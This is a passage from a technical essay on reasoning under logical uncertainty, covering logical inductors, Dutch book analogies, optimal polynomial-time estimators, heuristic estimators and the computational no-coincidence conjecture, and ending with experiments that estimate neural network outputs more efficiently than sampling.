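Solomonoff's mixture has a guarantee that holds from the first observation. For any program, the mixture assigns a sequence of any length at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the program assigns it. LIA's limit on each trader's winnings is similar but far looser, because LIA penalizes complicated programs much more heavily. The criterion doesn't require other logical inductors to meet even this limit.

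The two theories also have different purposes. Solomonoff's theory describes prediction by a reasoner who can compute anything, so it doesn't address how much computation prediction takes. Logical induction is supposed to describe a reasoner who is short of time, but LIA takes longer than many of the calculations it is meant to replace. Anyone who could run it long enough to get a sensible price for a claim about the 87,653rd digit of π could have calculated the digit long before. The theory does better with statements that are far harder to check than any day's prices are to compute, such as claims about the consistency of Peano arithmetic up to enormous proof lengths. For these, a logical inductor eventually gives good prices before direct calculation could settle them, though nobody knows from which day.

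The success of Solomonoff's recipe is some reason to hope that a form of logical induction that needs less computation could work, but this would have to be shown separately. Practical methods for combining experts are trusted because they have made good predictions on real problems, and logical induction doesn't yet have a comparable record.

### It can't choose what to think about

Even a much faster logical inductor would lack the ability to focus on a chosen question, which a reasoner with limited time needs. A mathematician who wants to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true can spend the week on related questions. Garrabrant and colleagues say that LIA does not do this and has no obvious way to steer its deliberations. Each day it runs the next traders on its list and prices whatever statements they trade in, including statements its user doesn't care about. To get a better price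 for Goldbach's conjecture, the user has to run the whole market for more days.

LIA's search for useful patterns is also undirected. It goes through all possible polynomial-time methods of detecting patterns and waits for some of them to make money, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "sheer brute force". A scientist, by contrast, may spend years looking for a theory that explains a particular puzzle.

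A user has some control before the market starts. The criterion allows any computable deductive process, so the user could choose one that publishes theorems about prime numbers first. The user could also put traders that specialize in prime numbers at the top of TradingFirm's list, where their weights are largest. But the user makes these choices once, using knowledge from outside the market. They don't enable LIA to detect, while it is running, that one line of reasoning is unproductive and another deserves more time.

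Reasoning about which calculations are worth doing is called metareasoning. Researchers such as Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald were studying it by 1991, and Savage asked for something similar when he called for a theory that accounts for the effort of thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program with limited resources could make these decisions. It would use a partly trained logical inductor to predict which facts are likely to bear on Goldbach's conjecture, and would train the inductor further when that seemed the best use of its time. They describe the idea as purely speculative.

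## Is being hard to exploit the right standard for these beliefs?

Nobody can say when a logical inductor's prices become good, so practical results can't justify the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues instead justify it by analogy with the Dutch book condition. Just as the laws of probability follow from that single condition, ten of the seventeen requirements follow from their single criterion, in addition to the two they designed it to meet. They conclude that it captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" about logical facts.

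### One condition with many consequences

Savage's rule for remote digits of π is one of these consequences. Suppose each day's statement claims that some remote digit is a 7. One in ten of the statements is true, and no efficient program can pick out a group of them with a different rate. If the market kept charging 15 cents, a trader could sell shares and gain 5 cents each on average. It could limit its losses while its gains grew by staking a small part of its money at a time and waiting for each result. A similar trader would profit from any other lasting gap, so the price has to approach 10 cents. The criterion itself doesn't mention frequencies. "Logical Induction" proves calibration, coherence and trust in later prices in much the same way.

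The ten requirements that follow from the criterion support it, though less than their number suggests. The criterion covers every efficient trader, so it implies any requirement whose violation such a trader could profit from. It is more surprising that a program can meet such a broad condition.

The analogy with Dutch book arguments is also incomplete. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, Lehman and Kemeny proved in 1955 that odds obeying the laws of probability never allow a Dutch book, so avoiding Dutch books is equivalent to obeying those laws. Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that their criterion implies the listed properties, so a market with all those properties might still be exploitable in some other way.

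A different kind of converse does hold, in that every logical inductor, whatever its program looks like, sets prices that a market containing all the efficient traders could have set. To show this for a given logical inductor, we add up the orders of all the efficient traders, with budgets and weights as in TradingFirm, and introduce one more trader who takes the other side of every order. All orders then balance at the logical inductor's prices. The extra trader loses only what the others gain, and each of the others can gain only a limited amount. Because there are infinitely many of them, the weights must be small enough to keep their total gain finite, which may mean choosing the weights to suit the particular market. The extra trader then never runs out of money.

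### Bets that nobody has to place

A person can avoid a Dutch book by refusing to bet. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, raises the broader worry that betting arguments connect beliefs to preferences, which are not clearly a matter of knowledge and evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an incoherent person who faces a sure loss would be certain to win if the bookmaker reversed every bet, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls the Czech Book. The encyclopedia's entry also includes a case close to logical uncertainty. Someone who knows that a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but not which, may reasonably be 50 percent sure of it while knowing that 50 cents can't be the fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it is true.

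The usual reply, which some philosophers trace to Ramsey, is that the bets merely reveal a fault in the beliefs. A person who puts 60 percent on rain and 60 percent on no rain evaluates options inconsistently even if she never bets. According to the encyclopedia's entry, a version of this reply holds given idealized assumptions about how beliefs guide the evaluation of options, but it is doubtful that rationality requires people to remove inconsistencies they could find only through subtle or complex logic.

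Logical induction avoids much of this dispute. Its traders are formulas and its money is a running total, so it doesn't matter whether anyone would accept the bets. A trader that exploits the market amounts to a description of a pattern that a fast program can recognize but the prices never come to reflect. Reversing the trader's orders would give the market unlimited gains, but the prices would still not reflect the pattern. The criterion also allows someone to be 50 percent sure of an unfamiliar theorem, since one such price can't cause an unlimited loss.

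### Does it matter which traders count?

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for convenience, and a standard of rationality that depends on a convenient choice looks arbitrary. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* gives a partial answer. Keeping only a logical inductor's prices for days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on produces a market that meets the criterion against exponential-time traders, relative to the theorems published by those days. For example, a trader that takes 8ⁿ steps on the nth of these days takes (2ⁿ)³ steps on day 2ⁿ, which is polynomial in the day's number, so the original market already withstands it. The choice of traders therefore largely determines how fast good prices arrive. However, a market with good prices on the selected days need not be a logical inductor, because its prices might never settle on the days between.

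The choice still has odd effects. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives an example of two good forecasters whose average is not a good forecaster. A version with a 50-cent threshold goes as follows.

1. Let χₙ be the statement "the first market's price for χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". If the first market is a logical inductor, its day-n price for χₙ tends to 50 cents.
2. Build a second market that withstands even traders with enough time to run the first market's program. Its price for χₙ is close to $1 when χₙ is true and close to 0 when it is false. It is also a logical inductor, because it withstands all the polynomial-time traders.
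3. The average of the two prices is near 75 cents when χₙ is true and near 25 cents when it is false. A trader can buy whenever the average is above 50 cents and sell whenever it is below, gaining about 25 cents each time.

The averaged market fails because its prices reveal the answers without fully reflecting them. The first market passes with a price of 50 cents because no efficient trader can do better against it, although the second market's prices are far more accurate for the same statements. Passing the test means a reasoner makes full use of a certain amount of computation, and two reasoners who pass can differ greatly in how much they know.

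### Losses that are limited but large

A reasoner can lose any finite amount and still meet the criterion. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES) (2020)* says the theory lacks effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for various tasks and sets no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, hold that no theory can determine the right odds for a bet on Goldbach's conjecture, or the best way to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem. In their view, a rational agent can only be required to learn good behaviour over a long series of problems. This is a good reply to anyone who wants one theory to settle every question by a deadline, but less ambitious theories can give useful guarantees after finitely many rounds.

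Defensive forecasting, developed by Vladimir Vovk, Glenn Shafer and colleagues, is an example. As explained earlier, a forecaster who knows a bettor's continuous rule can stop the bettor from gaining on any round. Let eₙ be the outcome of round n, which is 1 or 0, minus the forecast, and suppose the bettor's stake on each round is the sum of all the earlier errors. Expanding a square gives

(e₁ + … + e_N)² = (e₁² + … + e_N²) + 2 × (the bettor's total gain) ≤ N,

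because no squared error exceeds 1 and the bettor's total gain is never positive. After 10,000 forecasts, the errors add up to at most 100, or one percentage point per forecast.

A forecaster could pass this test by announcing only 0 and 1, choosing 1 whenever earlier forecasts were too low overall and 0 whenever they were too high. To rule this out, the bettor also needs rules for checking the errors within each range of forecasts. The guarantee covers only the rules chosen for the test, and the forecaster learns each outcome before the next round. The test does not require the prices of many unresolved statements to be consistent with one another, which is the harder problem logical induction addresses.

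### The final prices fail the test

The criterion may also be too strict. A logical inductor's prices approach the limiting prices P∞, which look like the best beliefs it could have. But *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that a market using P∞ as its prices every day would be exploitable.

The argument uses strings of undecidable bits, like the symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … that stood for observations earlier. Exactly one of the 2ᵐ possible strings of length m is correct, so their prices add up to $1 and at least one of them costs 2⁻ᵐ dollars or less. A trader goes through the strings in order of length. Each day it sells yesterday's shares for what it paid, since the prices never change, and spends $1 on the next string. It never has more than $1 at risk. When it reaches the cheapest string of ten bits, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, each worth $1 if that string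 is correct. The cheapest string of twenty bits gets it more than a million. The trader's plausible net worth has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market.

The post suggests two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation. One is to count unlimited gains only if the worlds where they occur have positive probability under some suitable measure. The other is to require that the trader's net worth in some world grow towards infinity, not just jump occasionally. The trader above would not meet this second requirement, because in the world that favours it, it is down a dollar on most days and very rich on a few.

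A reply to the post sketches why the second change wouldn't help. A trader could look for statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … such that, for each n, a share in the claim that the first n are all true costs at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. It could then spend 2⁻ⁿ dollars on each claim, getting at least one share each time and spending less than $1 in total. If all the statements are true, its net worth grows without limit and stays high.

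Later discussion produced a third proposal, a weak criterion that does allow constant prices, and a claim that the weakening makes little difference for universal methods. These methods take any deductive process as input and must meet the criterion for all of them. Sam Eisenstat reportedly did most of the work on a theorem that every universal method meeting the weak criterion also meets the original one.

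Part of this is easy to check. Let φ be undecidable, and suppose one deductive process adds φ to its published statements on day 100 while another adds "not φ". The price of φ must approach $1 under the first process and $0 under the second, so no fixed price list can work for both. Universality therefore rules out the example that made the original criterion look too strict, but this doesn't prove that the two criteria coincide for universal methods. The researcher who reported that theorem was recalling it from memory, said it might need further technical assumptions, and later confirmed that nobody had written it up, so it is best treated as a plausible conjecture.

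Universality seems worth requiring in any case, since a market that works for only one deductive process may succeed because its designer knew in advance what the process would publish. LIA is already universal, because its proof works for every deductive process.

### Measuring errors and rewards

Philosophers also defend coherence by appealing to accuracy instead of bets. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a smaller total squared error in every logically possible case. This argument doesn't depend on preferences, but like the Dutch book argument, it requires logical omniscience because it covers only logically possible cases.

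*Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* describes logical uncertainty as the problem of designing a quickly computable function that predicts a slowly computable one. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, turns this into an exact standard based on squared error. For each size k, a probability distribution generates questions x, such as "is this random k-digit number prime?" An estimator P gives each question a number in time polynomial in k. It is optimal if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

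average of (P(x) − truth)² ≤ average of (Q(x) − truth)² + ε(k),

where truth is 1 or 0 and ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. If one question in ten has the answer "yes" and no efficient program can tell which, answering 0.1 every time gives an average squared error of 0.09, while answering 0.5 gives 0.25. Logical induction limits the computing time of the traders, and Kosoy limits that of the rivals.

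Kosoy proves that these estimates behave much like probabilities. Under some technical conditions, they are calibrated, and the estimates for two incompatible properties add up to an optimal estimate that one or the other holds. Dividing the estimate that two properties both hold by the estimate for the first gives an optimal estimate for the second given the first, provided the first isn't too rare. Multiplying the estimates for two properties gives an optimal estimate that both hold when learning whether one holds doesn't help a polynomial-time program with the other, in a sense Kosoy makes precise.

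Proving that a particular estimator is optimal is usually hard, because it means proving that no efficient program does better. Kosoy therefore proves more generally that optimal estimators exist, using a looser allowance for error than the negligible one above. One theorem covers every problem of this kind if the estimator receives a short string of advice for each size. The advice need not be computable. Another theorem covers problems where a program can generate random questions along with estimates of their answers that are right on average. The estimator then tries all short programs on a sample of these questions and uses the one with the smallest error.

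Kosoy prefers questions that a direct test can settle in a known time, and doubts that a probability for "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a clear meaning. If an odd perfect number exists, finding it could take arbitrarily long. Logical inductors assign probabilities to such statements, and also to undecidable ones, but optimal estimators have a clearer test of success on the questions they cover.

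Oesterheld and colleagues judge an agent by its choices. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, estimates the reward, and then receives it. Their standard requires that the agent's estimates not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. It also requires the agent to keep testing any efficient hypothesis that keeps recommending an option and predicting a higher reward than the agent expects. The agent may keep rejecting such a hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

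Suppose each round offers a choice between a sure 30 cents and an option that pays a dollar if some far-out binary digit of π is a 1. An agent that always takes the 30 cents, and expects 30 cents, never overestimates. But suppose one hypothesis recommends choosing the digit every time and predicts a payoff of 49 cents. If no efficient method can predict the digits, the agent earns about 50 cents on average when it tests this hypothesis by choosing the digit, so it can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. The agent must therefore eventually expect at least 49 cents. Since it can't overestimate on average, it must also earn that much on average, which it can do only by choosing the digit.

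A computationally limited agent can meet this standard. If every round includes an option that guarantees some amount, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average, so it avoids Dutch books in the limit. The standard also works for choices that refer to the agent itself, such as one where the first option pays 50 cents and the second pays a dollar only if the agent's program picks the first. A logically omniscient agent that maximized its reward would contradict itself here, because knowing its own choice would make the other option better. The agents Oesterheld and colleagues describe learn to take the 50 cents.

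| Standard | What the reasoner must do | What remains outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | let no efficient trader gain without limit at limited risk | any bound on when prices become good |
| Defensive forecasting | let chosen betting rules gain nothing on any round | relations between unresolved statements |
| Optimal estimators | match the squared error of every polynomial-time rival | undecidable statements |
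| Bounded inductive rationality | test promising hypotheses and avoid overestimating rewards | beliefs that no choice depends on |

None of the other three standards replaces logical induction for a reasoner who needs connected beliefs about all of mathematics. Squared error is the more natural test for someone who only has to answer many questions of one kind.

### Assuming something false

Mathematicians sometimes reason about what would follow if a known theorem were false. For example, if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be an elliptic curve of a kind that Andrew Wiles and others proved impossible. This conclusion seems much more sensible than "7 would be even", although both are equally correct in ordinary logic, where every statement follows from a contradiction.

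If the axioms refute ψ, a logical inductor's prices for ψ and for "φ and ψ" both go to zero. The price of φ given ψ is the second price divided by the first, and the criterion puts almost no limit on this ratio. A trader who thinks it is too low can buy a share of "φ and ψ" and sell a fraction of a share of ψ. Once ψ is refuted, both shares are worthless, and the trader keeps at most the price of ψ. Selling ψ alone carries no risk because the axioms refute it, so a logical inductor limits the total that any efficient trader can earn that way. Correcting the ratio earns even less, so traders can't exploit absurd ratios.

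The ratios may well be sensible before anyone publishes a refutation, but the criterion gives no rule for what consequences each false assumption should have. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid one form of this question because their theory doesn't define the reward of an option the agent didn't take.

### Credit for explaining what was already known

The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. When Yitang Zhang proved a weaker bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident in the conjecture, and they open their paper by asking how much more confident they should be. A logical inductor can raise the probability it assigns to the conjecture when such a theorem appears, but the logical induction criterion doesn't determine by how much.

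The problem of old evidence raises the same difficulty. Let T be general relativity and E the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already accept. The statement "if T, then E" costs about $1 before Einstein does any calculation, since a conditional is true whenever its second half is. He must therefore have discovered a different statement, L, namely that one can derive E from T.

Suppose T costs 30 cents, L costs 40 cents, and "T and L" costs 20 cents. The price of T given L is then 20/40, so a market that follows its conditional prices raises T from 30 to 50 cents when someone publishes the derivation. If "T and L" had cost 12 cents, the derivation would have left T at 30 cents, and a logical inductor could have priced "T and L" at either 12 or 20 cents on that day. Scientists also give less credit to a theory that its inventor adjusted to fit Mercury's orbit than to one that fits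 the orbit without adjustment, even though E follows from both. The criterion contains no rule for telling these cases apart.

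## How does a heuristic estimator guess the result of a computation?

The logical induction criterion doesn't specify how much a new argument should change a probability. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a program that would, and they call it a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity and a set of heuristic arguments, which support an estimate without proving it, and efficiently returns a best guess. Nobody has found a satisfactory heuristic estimator yet, so the paper mainly describes how one should behave and works through examples by hand.

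### Answering before there is a proof

A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof. It outputs "true" if the text proves the statement, "false" if the text refutes it, and "don't know" otherwise. Nobody has proved or refuted the twin prime conjecture, so a checker can only output "don't know", however good the informal reasons for believing it are. A heuristic estimator always returns a number, even when it is given no arguments. The number is a probability for a statement and an expected value for other quantities, such as the average output of a program.

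One valid proof settles a question, but heuristic arguments are defeasible, meaning that a further argument can overturn them. A heuristic estimator therefore takes a set of arguments as input. If Alice gives a reason to think a statement is true and Bob gives a reason to think it is false, the estimator has to combine the two.

Most of the guessing comes from one default rule, the presumption of independence. If we have estimates for A and for B and know nothing about how they are related, we treat them as independent:

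P(A and B) ≈ P(A) · P(B).

The same rule applies to quantities. The estimator estimates the expected value of XY as the expected value of X times that of Y. Mathematicians have long reasoned this way, and Christiano and colleagues credit Terence Tao with stating the rule in almost this form in 2012. In their examples, applying this rule is the only step that isn't ordinary deduction.

One of the examples is SHA-256, a widely used program that turns data into a string of 256 bits. Does any 256-bit input produce an output of all zeros? The code already determines the answer, but nobody knows it. If we treat the inputs to each step as independent, every output bit is 0 half the time, and a given input produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs. Treating their outputs as independent too, the probability that at least one is all zeros is

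1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶) ≈ 1 − 1/e,

or about 63 percent.

### Counting twin primes

A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and so is the number two above it. Under the presumption of independence, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes, such as 11 and 13, up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, and the same presumption gives a probability of 1 to the twin prime conjecture, which states that there are infinitely many such pairs.

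Whether x is prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime. If x is a prime above 2, then x is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Other divisors also affect the estimate. If divisibility by 3 were independent for the two numbers, the probability that neither is divisible by 3 would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The actual probability is 1/3, because x must leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. The estimator must therefore multiply its estimate by (1/3) ÷ (4/9) = 3/4.

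| Divisor | Neither number divisible, if independent | Neither number divisible, in fact | Correction | All corrections so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | 15/16 | 1.41 |

Continuing through all the primes gives a correction factor of about 1.32. For N = 1,000,000, the first estimate is about 5,240 pairs and the corrected one about 6,920. The true count is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap arises because smaller numbers are prime at a higher rate than 1/ln N. Adding up 1.32/(ln x)² for each x up to a million gives about 8,250, which is within 1 percent of the true count.

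### Two ways for the estimate to be wrong

An estimate like this can miss by chance. The estimate for the range from 10,000 to 10,100 is one or two pairs of twin primes, but there are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. If the pairs were independent events, four or more would occur about 7 percent of the time, so this miss is no reason to doubt the method.

The estimate can also be wrong because we overlooked a relation between the numbers. If we count pairs of primes that differ by 1 instead of 2, the same reasoning predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, and infinitely many in total with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

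Christiano and colleagues say that the estimator's probabilities cover only the first kind of error. A probability of 1 means that, given the relations noticed so far, chance alone would almost never make the statement false. It doesn't measure how likely someone is to notice another relation. The probabilities are therefore hard to use on their own, because deciding how much to rely on an estimate also requires judging how thoroughly people have looked for relations.

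### Following a circuit step by step

A Boolean circuit is a fixed list of simple operations on bits, and the task is to estimate how often it outputs 1 when each input bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Take the circuit

(a and b) and (b and c).

The simplest estimator goes through the operations in order and treats the two inputs to each one as independent. It gives "a and b" a probability of 1/4, does the same for "b and c", and multiplies them to get 1/16. The estimator can then take into account an argument that b appears in both halves. Whenever "a and b" is 1, b is 1, so "b and c" is 1 half the time. The estimate rises to 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is correct because the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1.

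The circuit that Christiano and colleagues use has three inputs, and its last operation outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier "and" operations does. The simple estimator gives each of these a probability of 3/8, so its final estimate is

(3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64,

or about 47 percent. But the two "and" operations share an input, so they agree more often than independent ones would. The circuit outputs 1 for only two of its eight possible inputs, 1,0,0 and 0,0,1, so the true value is 2/8.

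Eight inputs are few enough to check one by one. For a circuit with hundreds of input bits, the usual method is to run it on a random sample of inputs, which works well unless the output is very rarely 1. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples. An argument that the output is 1 only if 256 apparently unrelated bits are all 1 might quickly give an estimate of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. A second argument, that two of those bits are almost always equal, would double the estimate to about 2⁻²⁵⁵.

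### Six properties

Christiano and colleagues list six properties a good estimator should have. Let Ẽ(X, S) be its estimate of a quantity X given a set S of arguments.

1. **Constants.** The estimate of a known number c is that number: Ẽ(c, S) = c.
2. **Linearity.** For any fixed numbers a and b, Ẽ(aX + bY, S) = a·Ẽ(X, S) + b·Ẽ(Y, S).
3. **Respect for proofs.** For any proof that X ≥ 0, there is a matching heuristic argument that guarantees Ẽ(X, S) ≥ 0 whenever S contains it.
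4. **Irrelevant arguments.** Adding an argument r that has no bearing on X changes nothing: Ẽ(X, S with r) = Ẽ(X, S).
5. **Repetition and order.** Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
6. **Presumption of independence.** If S gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, Ẽ(XY, S) = Ẽ(X, S)·Ẽ(Y, S).

The fourth and sixth are informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related. The third applies only to proofs that someone has supplied, so the estimator doesn't have to be logically omniscient. It can give a digit of π a 10 percent chance of being a 7 until it receives the calculation.

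The list rules out, for example, an estimator that accepts only proofs that X lies between two bounds and returns the midpoint of the best bounds proved so far. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) each lie between 0 and 1, so this estimator gives each of them 1/2, for a total of 2. But exactly one of the products is 1 and the others are 0, so their sum is always 1, and the estimator violates linearity. The presumption of independence gives each product 1/4, for the correct total of 1.

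The list doesn't cover how to combine arguments that disagree. Suppose some towns are joined by one-way roads, each with a positive weight. The weight of a round trip is the product of the weights of its roads, and we want the total weight of all round trips that visit every town once. One argument corrects a rough estimate using the average weight of the roads out of each town, and another uses the roads into each town. Suppose the rough estimate is 100, and the first argument alone would change it to 50 and the second alone to 300. If we treat the two corrections as independent, the new estimate is 100 × 0.5 × 3 = 150.

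Christiano and colleagues found that this combination was more accurate than either argument alone on many kinds of random road networks. But when a few roads had most of the weight, it was worse than the rough estimate. Both corrections partly reflected the chance of picking the same heavy road twice, so they were related. When the researchers allowed for this, the estimate was better than either argument alone in most cases. They could repair the rule because they understood the problem, but an estimator would have to make such repairs from the arguments it receives.

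### Fermat's equation

By Fermat's last theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. We can estimate how likely a solution is for n = 4. Let a be the larger of a and b. For a given a, the sum a⁴ + b⁴ lies between a⁴ and 2a⁴, a range of a⁴ numbers. This range contains one such sum for each of the a possible values of b, and about 0.19a fourth powers. If the sums and the fourth powers are independent, the expected number of matches is a × 0.19a ÷ a⁴, or 0.19/a².

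For a = 6, the only fourth power in the range is 7⁴, so the chance of a match is 6 × 1 ÷ 1,296, or about half a percent. Combining the chances for every a gives a 2.8 percent probability that the equation has any solution. Further considerations then change this probability.

| Consideration | Estimate for n = 4 |
|---|---|
| Independence throughout | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
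| A solution whose numbers share a factor is a multiple of a smaller solution | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

The second row takes one calculation. If 6⁴ + b⁴ = 7⁴, then b⁴ = 2,401 − 1,296 = 1,105, which lies between 5⁴ = 625 and 6⁴ = 1,296 and so isn't a fourth power. Checking more small cases soon brings the probability of a solution close to zero, because most of the 2.8 percent came from small numbers.

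Fermat proved that n = 4 has no solution, so the last two considerations moved the estimate away from the truth even though both are valid. Christiano and colleagues accept that this will happen with any estimator, however good. For example, suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof increases the error from 1 to 2.

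This makes it risky to accept arguments from someone with a stake in the answer, who could supply only the arguments that push the estimate one way. The paper therefore proposes a test in which the estimator receives a formal version of a well-understood argument, such as the one for twin primes, and an adversary then adds any other arguments they like. The estimate should barely change, because any real correction to the standard estimate would be a major discovery in number theory.

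For n = 3, the method assigns probability 1 to a solution existing, but none exists. It gets this probability because the expected number of matches for each a is about 0.26/a, and the sum over all a is infinite. The estimate predicts about three solutions among numbers up to a million. Under that estimate, the chance of finding none is about 1/e³, or 5 percent, so the absence of solutions in that range is suspicious but not decisive.

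Fermat's equation has no solutions for n = 3 because of how its solutions would be related. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and mathematicians proved that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, so the probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0. The formula is far from obvious, but noticing it is much easier than proving Fermat's last theorem, and mathematicians did so centuries earlier.

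The same method did better than Leonhard Euler on a similar equation. In 1769 he conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution, whereas the heuristic estimate predicts infinitely many that are very far apart. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution is

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Christiano and colleagues randomly sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory to see how widely such arguments apply. They estimate they could find a heuristic argument they consider convincing for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because they were judging their own arguments without a formal standard.

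### A candidate that returns impossible values

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, has all of them except respect for proofs. It estimates the average output of a circuit that adds and multiplies numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). At each step it tracks the mean of every intermediate value and how strongly pairs of values vary together. It can also track relations among three or more values that the pairwise relations don't explain. The numbers that measure all of these are called cumulants. The program tracks the cumulants specified by an argument and assumes that the others are zero.

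Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, and the program knows that it is 0.9 for X and Y and 0.9 for Y and Z. It isn't tracking the covariance of X and Z, so it uses 0. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2.

A square is never negative, so this is impossible. Similarly, the program can return probabilities below 0 or above 1 for Boolean circuits.

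For X and Z, a better default for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.42 instead of −1.2. Replacing every negative estimate with 0 would discard the information behind it, and a simple version of this repair would violate linearity. Christiano and colleagues could repair the estimates efficiently when only pairwise relations were missing, but they knew of no way to handle relations among more quantities without an exponential slowdown.

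### Must a surprising fact have a reason?

An estimator can correct a wrong guess only if there is an argument to give it. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 usually outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians later found a heuristic explanation, though their proofs assume strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

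*A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into an exact conjecture. Like Christiano, Neyman and Xu's paper, it came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which never give two different inputs the same output. Each circuit takes and returns 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

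There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of their outputs would end in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so about 2ⁿ of them should. The probability that none does is about e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 10, more than a million inputs end in ten zeros and about 1,024 of their outputs should too, so the probability that none does is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit obviously has the property, since it turns the final zeros into ones.

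The conjecture says that there is a fast checking program with two features.

- For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short argument makes the program accept it.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no argument does.

The program may accept some circuits that lack the property, so acceptance shows only that the property is plausible. If the second condition covered every circuit without the property, the arguments would be short proofs, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts believe is false.

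An earlier version, which used circuits that output 1 on every input, was too easy to satisfy. A program could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1, without reading any argument. The current version avoids this problem because sampling may never find an input that breaks the pattern.

Nobody has proved the conjecture, and the Alignment Research Center suspects that it is undecidable in ZFC. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) shows that certain wide neural networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs, and proposes using these networks in place of the conjecture's random circuits.

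### Estimating the average output of a neural network

The researchers want such estimators because an AI system might fail catastrophically on inputs so rare that testers never encounter them. An estimator could use the system's internal structure to estimate that risk, and developers could then train the system to reduce it.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more measurable goal, which *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. Suppose running a network on 10,000 random inputs gives an estimate of its average output with a certain expected error. According to the principle, some estimator could do at least as well in about the same time by deducing its answer from the network's structure. The estimator may use an explanation about as long as the network's list of parameters. Since that explanation could simply contain the answer, the full version requires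 the estimator to match sampling on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, compare the two methods on multilayer perceptrons. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a fixed function to each sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. They chose a network's weights at random, kept them fixed, and used each method to estimate that network's average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

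Their method is an improved form of cumulant propagation. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out the approximate cumulants after each layer in turn, without running any input through the network. It tracks joint relations among at most K values, with K ranging from 1 to 4 in the experiments. The researchers estimated the true averages from about 17 billion samples, then compared the squared errors of the two methods for the same number of arithmetic operations.

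| Hidden layers (256 values each) | Best versions of the new method against sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times better |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | worse once K reaches 4 |

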